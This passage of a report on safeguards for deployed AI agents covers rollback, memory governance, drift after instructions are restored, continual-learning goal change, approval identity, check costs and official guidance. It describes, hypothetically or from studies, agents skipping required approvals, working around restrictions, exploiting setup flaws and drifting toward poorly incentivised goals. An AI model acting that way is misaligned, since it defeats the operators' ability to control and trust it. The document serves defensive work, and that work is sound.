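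Zheng and colleagues propose recording every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the record. If the call repeated an earlier one, the agent would get the old result and nothing would run. If it differed in a way that mattered, such as a new recipient, the system would block it until somebody explicitly chose to start a new branch of the task. They did not build this, and the model could misjudge a call. For refunds, the shop could more easily use an identifier tied to the broken item, as suggested for the two payments agents, which would reveal the duplicate without relying on a model's judgement.

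### Compensating for what can't be undone

Software that can't reverse an action may be able to offset it with another, called a compensating action. Ding and colleagues describe agent systems that borrow this idea from sagas, a method for long transactions in distributed databases. Each step in a saga has a compensating action, and if a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps. Suppose the assistant reserves $80 of a customer's monthly allowance, issues $80 in store credit and books a courier to collect a broken lamp. If the booking fails, the software cancels the credit and then releases the reservation.

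This assumes that every step has a compensation that will still work when it is needed. Cancelling a credit, for example, achieves nothing if the customer has already spent it.

The refunds for the coffee machine and the blender need a different kind of repair. The customer may have been owed the money, so a program that reversed every refund traced to the March note could take back valid payments. Those refunds lacked the manager's approval. The manager should review both claims and, where a claim was valid, approve it late and record why. The question of whether to ask for the money back or accept the loss arises only for a refund she would have refused.

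The survey includes 27 works on rollback. Some restore stored facts, some unwind a partly finished task, and some deal with outside effects such as payments. Ding and colleagues think the total almost certainly overstates the work on outside effects. They found no rollback mechanism in the works from before 2025, and found one in only 9.5% of the works from 2026. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required, although Ding and colleagues mention two recent proposals for measuring recovery. The survey covers research on agents, but ordinary payment systems have handled reversals for decades, so a shop may already have better tools for reversing payments than for undoing changes to its assistant's memory.

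### A pilot test for stored state

Ding and colleagues also built a pilot test, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol. It feeds a memory system scripted events one at a time, such as a restart, a deletion request, a withdrawn permission or an instruction from an untrusted source. It then queries the system with neutral questions, reconstructs the system's state from the answers and scores that state with ordinary code.

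One score counts the obligations that the system meets, such as recording a deletion, refusing a task whose permission has expired or logging a rollback. A second score counts checks that nothing forbidden has leaked. A single score would overrate a system that stores nothing, since it has nothing to leak.

| System | Obligations met | Leak checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program built from the protocol's rules | 15 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
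| No memory | 0 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
| Three systems that store the full text of events | 7 of 15 each | 40 of 41 each |
| System that extracts short facts | 4 of 15 | 38 of 41 |
| Mem0, a memory package that also extracts facts | 3 of 15 | 36 of 41 |

One of three longer episodes resembles the shop's work, combining an approval policy for refunds with a message meant to redirect the money, an outdated retry and a request to delete a payment card. Across the three episodes, the reference program met all nine obligations and the full-text systems met four.

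The reference program applies the same rules that the test checks, so its perfect score shows only that the test can be passed. The other systems ran on small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and had nowhere to record a permission's current version or a list of deletions. Ding and colleagues say the obvious next experiment, which they have not run, is to add those records to a system that extracts facts and test it again. Until then, the low scores could mean either that these memory designs are unsuitable or just that they lack a few fields.

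The test also checks only whether a system logged a rollback, not whether the repair worked, how long it took or what it cost. The shop therefore couldn't tell from a perfect score whether it could recover from the March note.

### Restoring the instructions may not restore the behaviour

Some agents can also edit their own instructions. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides a persistent agent into five layers that can change: its original training, the later training that shapes its conduct, its self-description, its memory, and any changes during use to its weights (the numbers inside a model that training sets). A self-description is a text file, so a reviewer can compare versions and restore an old one. Memory is also readable, but its effect on later decisions is harder to judge. Changes to weights are barely readable.

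Tallam scores how hard a layer is to govern as:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

A layer scores high if it changes often (μ), strongly affects other behaviour (c), is hard to reverse (low r) and is hard to observe (low o). The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With Tallam's example values, which are not measurements, self-description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights 0.90. The scores illustrate the worry that a reviewer may watch the self-description because it is easy to read, while the important changes happen in memory.

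Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1-mini. The agent's original self-description told it to be careful and open about uncertainty, and an edited version told it to be brief and decisive. In a training phase under the edited version, a user repeatedly asked for quick answers with few caveats, and the agent could save these requests to memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory. Each version of the agent advised on five tasks, including a suspicious payment and an urgent software fix, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7.

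| Self-description | Memory from training | Brief, decisive style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | No | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the shift that survived the restoration was:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

One small experiment by a single author shows little more than that this can happen. It used one family of models, five tasks and one model as judge, and Tallam reports no repeat runs or error bars. Both edited versions also scored the maximum of 7, so the scale could not show whether memory had strengthened the shift.

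A more serious problem is that no version of the agent had the original self-description and the same user requests from the beginning. Such an agent might also have scored 5.4, simply because it was doing what the user had asked. The leftover shift would then come from following a stored preference, not from the edited description. A replication should include that version, repeat every run many times and use several models. The general effect is still plausible, since several models in Menon and colleagues' tests kept following a bad history despite correct instructions.

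### Agents that keep learning after approval

In continual learning, an agent keeps learning from its work after release, either by saving text or by changing its weights. A forum analysis, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways this could change an agent's goals.

An agent may learn from poor incentives. A developer can choose training tasks that reward good conduct, but nobody chooses a shop's daily work for that purpose. If the refund assistant learned from how quickly it closed cases, it might start approving doubtful claims. The analysis compares this with people who become less honest about their time because they are paid by the hour.

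An agent may also reflect on conflicting goals and adopt a simpler, broader one. The assistant might decide that the returns policy exists only to keep customers happy, save that conclusion and start making exceptions. Goals could then spread between agents through a shared memory or shared changes to their weights.

These are arguments rather than experimental results, and the analysis acknowledges that other researchers disagree about whether reflection would change an agent's values. Learning from poor incentives needs the fewest assumptions, because the agent only has to get better at whatever it is rewarded for.

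How dangerous this would be depends on whether people can read what the agent has learned and whether there is a limit on how far it can move from the version its developer tested. Text notes are much safer in both respects because a reviewer can read and delete them. They are also easier to copy into another agent. Learning could improve safety too, because a developer could correct a mistake soon after it appeared, and monitors would also have the stored notes to inspect.

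### When is it still the agent that somebody approved?

Suppose the manager approved the refund assistant in January. By August it has the same model and instructions, but it has thousands of notes and has paid two refunds she never saw. She needs a way to decide whether her approval still covers it.

Having the **same weights** is easy to verify for a model that the shop runs itself, but it isn't enough. The assistant that skipped approval in June had the same weights as the one that would have asked for it in February. Keeping the same weights isn't necessary either, because the manager could approve a newer model after testing it.

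The March note also left the instructions unchanged. In Tallam's experiment, the agent with the restored self-description scored only 3.6 out of 7 for following that description.

The shop could check for the **same behaviour on a fixed test** by rerunning 50 old claims every month and comparing the decisions. This checks what the manager cares about, but the result depends on what is in the assistant's memory during the test. With an empty memory, the exemption would never appear. With the full memory, it would appear only if one of the 50 claims came from that customer and exceeded $100. According to the forum analysis, developers can't easily reproduce months of real experience before release, so their tests will reveal less about agents that learn. Some answers should also change when the policy does, and a fixed test doesn't show which ones.

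If the test is **a traceable chain of authorised changes**, the assistant is still the approved one as long as somebody with the right authority approved every change since January. This test comes closest to what approval means, and the March note fails it because nobody authorised a standing exemption. But small authorised changes can add up. If the manager approved a $10 increase in the approval limit every week, she might end the year with a limit she would have refused in January. Tallam calls this compositional drift and considers it the main danger in agents that modify themselves.

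The chain of recorded changes shows which decisions should differ from January's, and the behaviour test shows whether any others have changed too. The shop should run the test on a copy of the live assistant with its current memory, and add test claims that involve recently changed notes.

In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, Natangelo (2025) asks whether a system remains the same conversational partner over time. He names five requirements: memory that stays relevant, lasting goals, self-correction, a stable voice and set of positions, and a consistent role. The system may change its goals, but it must say so and record the revision, much as the shop's signed record keeps track of changes. As a standard for approval, the full list is too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. An assistant would fail it for an unexplained change of tone that put no refunds at risk, yet one with a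 steady character could keep applying a false exemption. The framework is also purely conceptual and sets no procedure or pass mark.

Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *ARTIFICIAL ID* that once an agent carries its state and its drive to act from one task to the next, alignment (whether its behaviour serves the people it works for) becomes a property of the whole continuing system, not just the model. That system includes the agent's memory, its authority and the information that reaches it.

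Shkolnikov's experiment doesn't test this claim, as he says himself. It used controllers with 20 parameters to steer a simulated bacterium. Controllers that stayed near food lasted longer and left more altered copies. When he reversed the food sensor, populations that could still change learned to find food again, while those that could not spent less than 1% of their time near it. He ran each condition three times, with no language model and no separate tasks. The March note supports his claim better, because two assistants with the same model would treat the coffee machine differently if only one had the note. The model still matters, since a bad history affects some models much less than others.

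If the whole system is what the manager approves, she needs to know which changes require a new approval. Tallam recommends matching the frequency of review to the deepest layer that is changing. For the shop, that could mean:

| Change | Before the assistant uses it |
|---|---|
| Note about one customer's preference or open case | No approval, but an employee reads a sample each month |
| Lesson that applies to many customers | An employee reviews it |
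| New limit or permission | The manager signs it, and the shop tests claims just above and below the limit |
| New model or changed weights | The shop repeats the full test with the current memory, and the manager approves the result |

Each month's results should also go beside January's, and not only the previous month's, because a gradual change may look harmless at every step.

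## Which deployments need which checks

If a shop added every available check to its refund assistant, the assistant would be slow and would keep stopping to ask for permission. Most deployments need only a few checks. Every deployment should start with input and output guardrails and only the tools and data that the job requires. Five questions then help an operator decide what to add:

1. **Can a sequence of steps cause harm that no single step shows?** If the rule is exact, like the $200 limit, put a running total in the tool's code. If applying the rule takes judgement, add a monitor that reads the trajectory.
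2. **Does authority pass to another agent?** If so, copy the rules word for word into the handover, narrow the second agent's permissions and make all the agents draw on one budget.
3. **Can stored state shape a later action?** If so, record where each item came from and what it covers, and keep permissions somewhere the agent can't write.
4. **Can the operator undo the effects?** If not, the check has to come before the action, and a person should approve the most costly actions.
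5. **Who can write to what the agent reads?** If outsiders can, screen that material as carefully as a user's messages, and never treat it as a source of authority.

Sequences, handovers and memory determine which kinds of check a deployment needs. Reversibility and outside access determine how strict those checks should be.

These five questions overlap with published lists of risk factors. Kim and colleagues rate an agent's flexibility along seven dimensions, including how far it relies on outside data, what actions it can take and how long its memory lasts. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives a similar list in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). That list also includes whether an outside company runs the agent, which the five questions omit. A shop that rents its assistant may be unable to inspect the memory or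 add a check to the refund tool, in which case it should give the assistant less to do.

Dayos, the company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

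Dayos considers everything in the automatic group fully reversible, including requests for access, but withdrawing access doesn't undo what somebody has already read or copied. A better test is whether the operator could still restore the earlier situation after the longest time a mistake might go unnoticed, which for Dayos could be two weeks or more.

Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's case studies, is unusually strict about who can add to what an agent reads. Its internal agents have access to as much company information as possible, but the agent that answers outsiders' questions has a separate, selected dataset, and employees vet each outside message before that agent receives it. Vetting every message would be far too slow for a shop's customer service. The internal agents also select the dataset, so the arrangement still depends on their judgement about what is safe to share.

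### Seven deployments compared

The table applies the five questions to seven kinds of deployment. Each row lists what to add to the starting guardrails and restricted permissions. "Inference" marks recommendations that rest mainly on reasoning. The other ratings are for individual checks, because researchers have rarely tested combinations.

| Deployment | Minimum additional checks | Main reason | Strength of evidence |
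|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering chatbot | None, if it makes no promises that depend on a customer's records | It only replies and keeps nothing | **Inference.** Tests measure how accurate guardrails are, not whether they are enough |
| Assistant over a fixed document store | Screen documents on arrival; remove outdated ones | One bad document can affect many answers | Moderate for screening; **inference** that nothing more is necessary |
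| Short tool-using task | Put exact limits and running totals in the tool's code; require approval before costly, irreversible actions | Permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result | Strong for exact limits; weaker for rules that need judgement |
| Coding agent working for hours | Use a sandbox; restore the rules after every summary; add a monitor that can pause the work; require approval before irreversible actions | The agent can lose its rules or work its way around a restriction | Strong that both happen; moderate for restoring rules; weak for monitors |
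| Team of agents | Copy rules word for word; issue narrow, expiring permissions; share one budget; filter internal messages | Limits can weaken or multiply at each handover | Moderate for filters, which researchers tested on older models; **inference** for handovers and budgets |
| Personal assistant with memory | Separate users' memories; record each note's source, scope and expiry; screen notes at saving and reading; keep permissions elsewhere | One false or outdated note can affect many later actions | Strong that false notes change behaviour; moderate for screening |
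| Agent that edits its own instructions | Have a person approve changes to goals, limits and permissions; rerun fixed tests with the current memory; keep old versions out of the agent's reach | The agent can change the rules that govern it | **Inference.** Tallam's small experiment shows only that restoring old instructions may not be enough |

A deployment often fits more than one row. The refund assistant that plans, delegates and remembers needs checks from three of them. Its refund tool can stop the third chair refund, the double allowance for the lamps and the exemption in the March note with just two measures, looking up approvals in the manager's system and keeping one total per customer.

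For document stores, a case described in the IMDA framework supports removing old files. Cyber Sierra's agent fills in security questionnaires from a company's policies and past answers. During development, the agent gave inaccurate answers when it found expired versions of a document. Cyber Sierra then recorded each document's version and expiry date and had ordinary software select the current one.

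A task counts as long, and its agent belongs in the coding agent's row, if it meets either of two conditions, regardless of how many hours it takes. The first is that software has started summarising the agent's transcript, because the summary may leave out a rule. The second is that the agent can keep trying to get past a restriction without anybody noticing, which could happen in a ten-minute task if the agent works quickly.

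If an agent edits its own instructions, a reviewer or a separate model has to judge whether each edit changes a working habit or a limit, because the agent may mislabel its own edit. The content of the edit matters more than where the agent saves it. For example, the agent might save "Regular customers don't need approval" under habits, next to a harmless one like "Look up the order number first", even though it changes a limit.

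### What the checks cost

Suppose a check wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that it interrupts a harmless 200-action task at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 = 1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

| False-alarm rate per action | Average false alarms in 200 actions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 63% |
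| 3.6% | 7.2 | 99.9% |

The lowest rate in the table comes from Anthropic's measurements of its classifiers on real traffic, and the highest comes from the benchmark for Uber's guardrail. Both systems check messages, not tool calls, so the table shows only how much a small difference in the rate matters over a long task. To keep the chance of an interruption below 5%, a check could wrongly stop at most about one in 3,900 harmless actions.

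In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. If a check wrongly flags one particular command, it will repeatedly interrupt tasks that use that command but not others. The average at the 0.5% rate is still one false alarm per task, but fewer tasks have one than if false alarms were independent.

Checking fewer actions can reduce interruptions more than slightly improving the check. If only 10 of the 200 actions are hard to undo and the check covers only those, the chance of an interruption falls from 63% to about 5%. Skipping the other 190 is safe only if a sandbox or a backup limits the damage they can do.

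**Delay** depends on the type of check. At the typical speed in Uber's load tests, 200 checks in a row would take about five seconds. The guards Liu and colleagues tested, which reason in writing first, would take between 85 and 158 seconds. That matters little for an agent that works for hours. For a customer waiting for a refund that takes five tool calls, these slower guards would add two to four seconds. If a person takes ten minutes to answer an alarm, a single false alarm takes more time than all 200 checks.

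Reading the whole trajectory repeatedly takes much more computation. Suppose each action adds 500 tokens to the transcript and a finished task has 100,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads everything after every action processes about 10 million tokens, while one that does so every 20 actions processes 550,000. Reusing earlier computation can avoid some of this processing. Less frequent checks give the agent more time to do damage, so a sensible schedule would combine a review every 20 actions with another before any irreversible action.

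Approval fatigue is harder to measure. Suppose the agents take 20,000 actions a day, two of them harmful, and a check catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless ones. A reviewer would receive about 102 alarms a day, only about two of them for harmful actions. A reviewer who approved every request without reading it would be right 98% of the time, and on most days would see no reason to change.

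IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything automatically, but here even a careful reviewer would reject only about 2% of requests. The operator could learn more by occasionally inserting a test request that a careful reviewer should refuse.

Software can also store approvals. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's examples, needs no approval to read files. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent for that project or command. This avoids many interruptions, but a permanent approval is also persistent state and can outlast the reason for it, as the March note did. CodeBuddy therefore requires approval again when a command resembles an approved one but includes something suspicious. Singapore's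 government technology agency, GovTech, instead let developers run agents in a sandbox where some commands need no approval.

**Privacy** limits how much a monitor should read and keep. As Kim and colleagues note, detailed logs make it easier to detect harm but expose more private information. AgentLeak showed that agents' internal messages often contain private facts that the task doesn't require. A monitor that reads those messages receives the same facts, and so does anyone who can open its logs. IMDA recommends that nobody be able to delete records of an agent's failures, which can conflict with a customer's request for deletion.

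Keeping private data out of the trajectory avoids much of this conflict. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, describes a payroll agent that works with employee reference codes and never receives names, salaries or bank details. Protected hardware holds that information, does the calculations and blocks any action outside the limits that the human resources director sets for each monthly run. The refund assistant could similarly work from an order number and an amount without receiving a card number. This approach is harder to apply to a complaint about a broken medical device, because the private detail is part of the claim.

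### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance generally supports giving more attention to authority and logs as agents gain the power to act. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on these questions for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The project excludes plain language models and systems that only retrieve documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*. The exclusion fits the first two rows of the table, where the assistant has no authority of its own to misuse, but it doesn't mean that NIST considers such systems safe.

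The proposal left open whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task, as Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports. After more than 600 responses, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten principles on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them:

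- Each agent should have its own identity, which an investigator can trace to whoever launched it.
- Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People should become involved when the stakes rise.
- The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try.
- The agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" for agents. Organisations should apply the ten principles according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment and the data and tools it can use. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* encourages industry to develop technical standards for agents.

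IMDA gives more specific advice for several of the deployments in the table. It generally prefers limits in software to instructions in a prompt, because an agent may forget the instructions or someone may bypass them.

The framework describes GovTech's gradual rollout of coding agents. GovTech first gave them only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. It built central logging and tested its controls before giving more people access.

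IMDA advises against running OpenClaw, the personal assistant in the inbox incident, on a device that holds sensitive data or in systems that handle financial transactions. It also recommends using several narrow agents instead of one with unlimited access. This would limit the damage any one agent could do but create handovers between agents, so an operator who follows the advice also needs the checks for a team of agents.

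For teams of agents, IMDA recommends using structured messages instead of free text and limiting access to shared memory. It also says that an agent's permissions should generally not be transferable. The front assistant then could not pass its authority to the card agent, so the manager's system would have to issue a separate permission. This rule is stricter than the delegation scheme South and colleagues proposed. It suits a shop with two payment agents but would be awkward for a system that creates dozens of temporary agents during a task.

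The advice is least detailed for agents that change themselves. IMDA recommends a full review when a model or an agent's level of autonomy changes, and gives refining a prompt as an example of a minor change that needs less review. A lighter review is reasonable when a developer corrects a sentence in a prompt, but an agent that can edit its own prompt could remove a spending limit by changing one line.

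IMDA names memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege abuse among the common threats to agents. For a fuller list, it refers readers to OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance.

US agencies have also published advice for when an agent has already escaped its limits. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released ten voluntary practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, though National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that they can apply to deployers too. The agencies recommend minimal access, computing environments used for only one run, and a quick way to stop an agent. They also tell operators to expect agents to frequently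 find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules. They count an action caused by an attacker's planted instructions as instructed. If a customer had planted the exemption in the refund assistant's memory, the unapproved $180 refund would therefore be a security attack, not a control incident. If the assistant created the exemption itself by shortening the manager's message, the refund could be a control incident, assuming $180 counts as significant. The distinction helps an investigator find the cause, but the shop has to make the same repairs to the assistant's memory either way.

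### Systems that combine several checks

Most checks protect an agent only if it can't go around them, so there is a good case for putting them in the software that runs every tool. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a system of this kind for agents that run on a user's own computer. The model only proposes actions, and the surrounding program decides whether to carry them out:

1. The model proposes a tool call.
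2. The software compares the call with the current permissions and the limits on files and networks.
3. If the rules require it, the software asks the user to confirm.
4. The software runs the tool, in a sandbox where one is available.
5. It records the decision and the result, so that someone can replay the events later.

Agentao manages memory, plug-ins and helper agents in the same software, so an operator can set rules in one place and search one record after a mistake. However, Jin and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantee, and they compare Agentao with other systems by features rather than test results. Their work shows that the parts can fit together, but it does not measure how much harm they prevent.

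Commercial products are starting to take a similar approach. In September 2026, Nvidia announced an open-source platform that combines monitoring, restricted workspaces and access control, according to IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*.

Agents have often had only some of these protections. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents, three for coding and three for using the web. All six had monitoring and at least partial output checks. Only the coding agents asked a person to approve actions, and only the web agents had protections for passwords and other credentials. None had identity management or tracked how untrusted data moved through the system. The review covered particular versions, and its literature search ended in October 2025, so some of these agents have probably improved since.

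Combining checks can also create new faults. Kim and colleagues give the example of a filter that removes suspicious instructions from a text but accidentally also removes the safety instructions a later guardrail relies on. In the shop, a privacy filter on handovers might remove an approval number because it resembles a card number, causing the refund tool to block a valid claim. The shop should test its checks together, with ordinary claims as well as attacks.

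### Four views on where to put the effort

Many security practitioners would keep ordinary guardrails but focus mainly on limiting what agents can access. Meghan Hollis, a Gartner analyst, says of building sandboxes from familiar security controls, "We've been doing this for decades", though she also recommends monitoring. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* argues that an agent's authority should match its task, the resource involved and the time it needs. NIST says many of the identity problems with agents are decades old.

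The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't depend on why an agent misbehaves. An agent without a delete tool can't use one, whether an attacker misled it or it forgot an instruction. But an agent can still do harm with permissions it needs, as the three chair refunds show. If agents with only the minimum permissions often caused serious harm, that would be strong evidence against relying on this approach. An escape from a badly built sandbox would be weaker evidence, because the operator might simply have failed to restrict the agent properly.

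An operator could avoid many memory problems by resetting the agent and erasing everything after each task. No prominent group seems to defend this as a complete solution, but Ding and colleagues give the main argument for it. They observe that an agent that resets will satisfy their five rules for stored state automatically. The US agencies apply a similar idea to infrastructure when they advise using a fresh computing environment for each run.

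Resetting takes few resources, is easy to verify, and may reduce usefulness less than expected. In the puzzle tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, three of the four coding agents eventually did no better with memory than without it. But customers with open claims would dislike having to start again. A reset also doesn't undo payments or stop an agent from losing its rules during one long task. The case for resetting would weaken if well-governed memory produced large, lasting benefits in real work with few harmful errors.

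A shop could also keep the assistant's notes and reset only its permissions. The assistant would remember the customer's broken kettle but start every conversation with only the permissions in the current approved record.

Ding and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues favour explicit rules for what an agent may store, do and pass on. Such rules keep the benefits of memory and delegation, and let the shop trace a bad refund to its cause. But somebody has to keep the records accurate, and errors in them can block legitimate work, as Zhang, Kweon and Han found with their task gate.

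Most of the evidence for explicit governance comes from simulations, replays and small pilots. A fair test would compare explicit governance with tight permissions and regular resets on the same work. If the governed agents caused as much harm, or if staff couldn't keep the records up to date, the extra effort would be hard to justify.

**One option is to rely on better models and a monitor.** OpenAI comes closest to this in its account of its long-running model, though it also restricts what its agents can access. Training and monitoring can cover rules that nobody can state exactly, such as "Don't work around the shop's controls". IMDA agrees that model-based safeguards can work best where fixed rules can't describe the risk.

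There is already substantial evidence against relying on this approach alone, including the UK AI Security Institute's tests of inherited misconduct and monitors' failures on long sessions. The monitor may also accept the same bad reasoning as the agent, especially if both come from the same developer. This assessment would change only if an outside group found that a monitor misses very little serious harm on long, realistic tasks without stopping too much legitimate work.

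These views imply different uses of the same budget, so an operator could test them. A company with many similar tasks could assign them at random to four versions of an agent, one for each view, and count the harmful actions, wrongly blocked tasks and hours of staff time. Serious harm is rare, so the trial would have to be large or include simulated attacks. It should also run for months, because memory would have little time to help or go wrong in a short trial.
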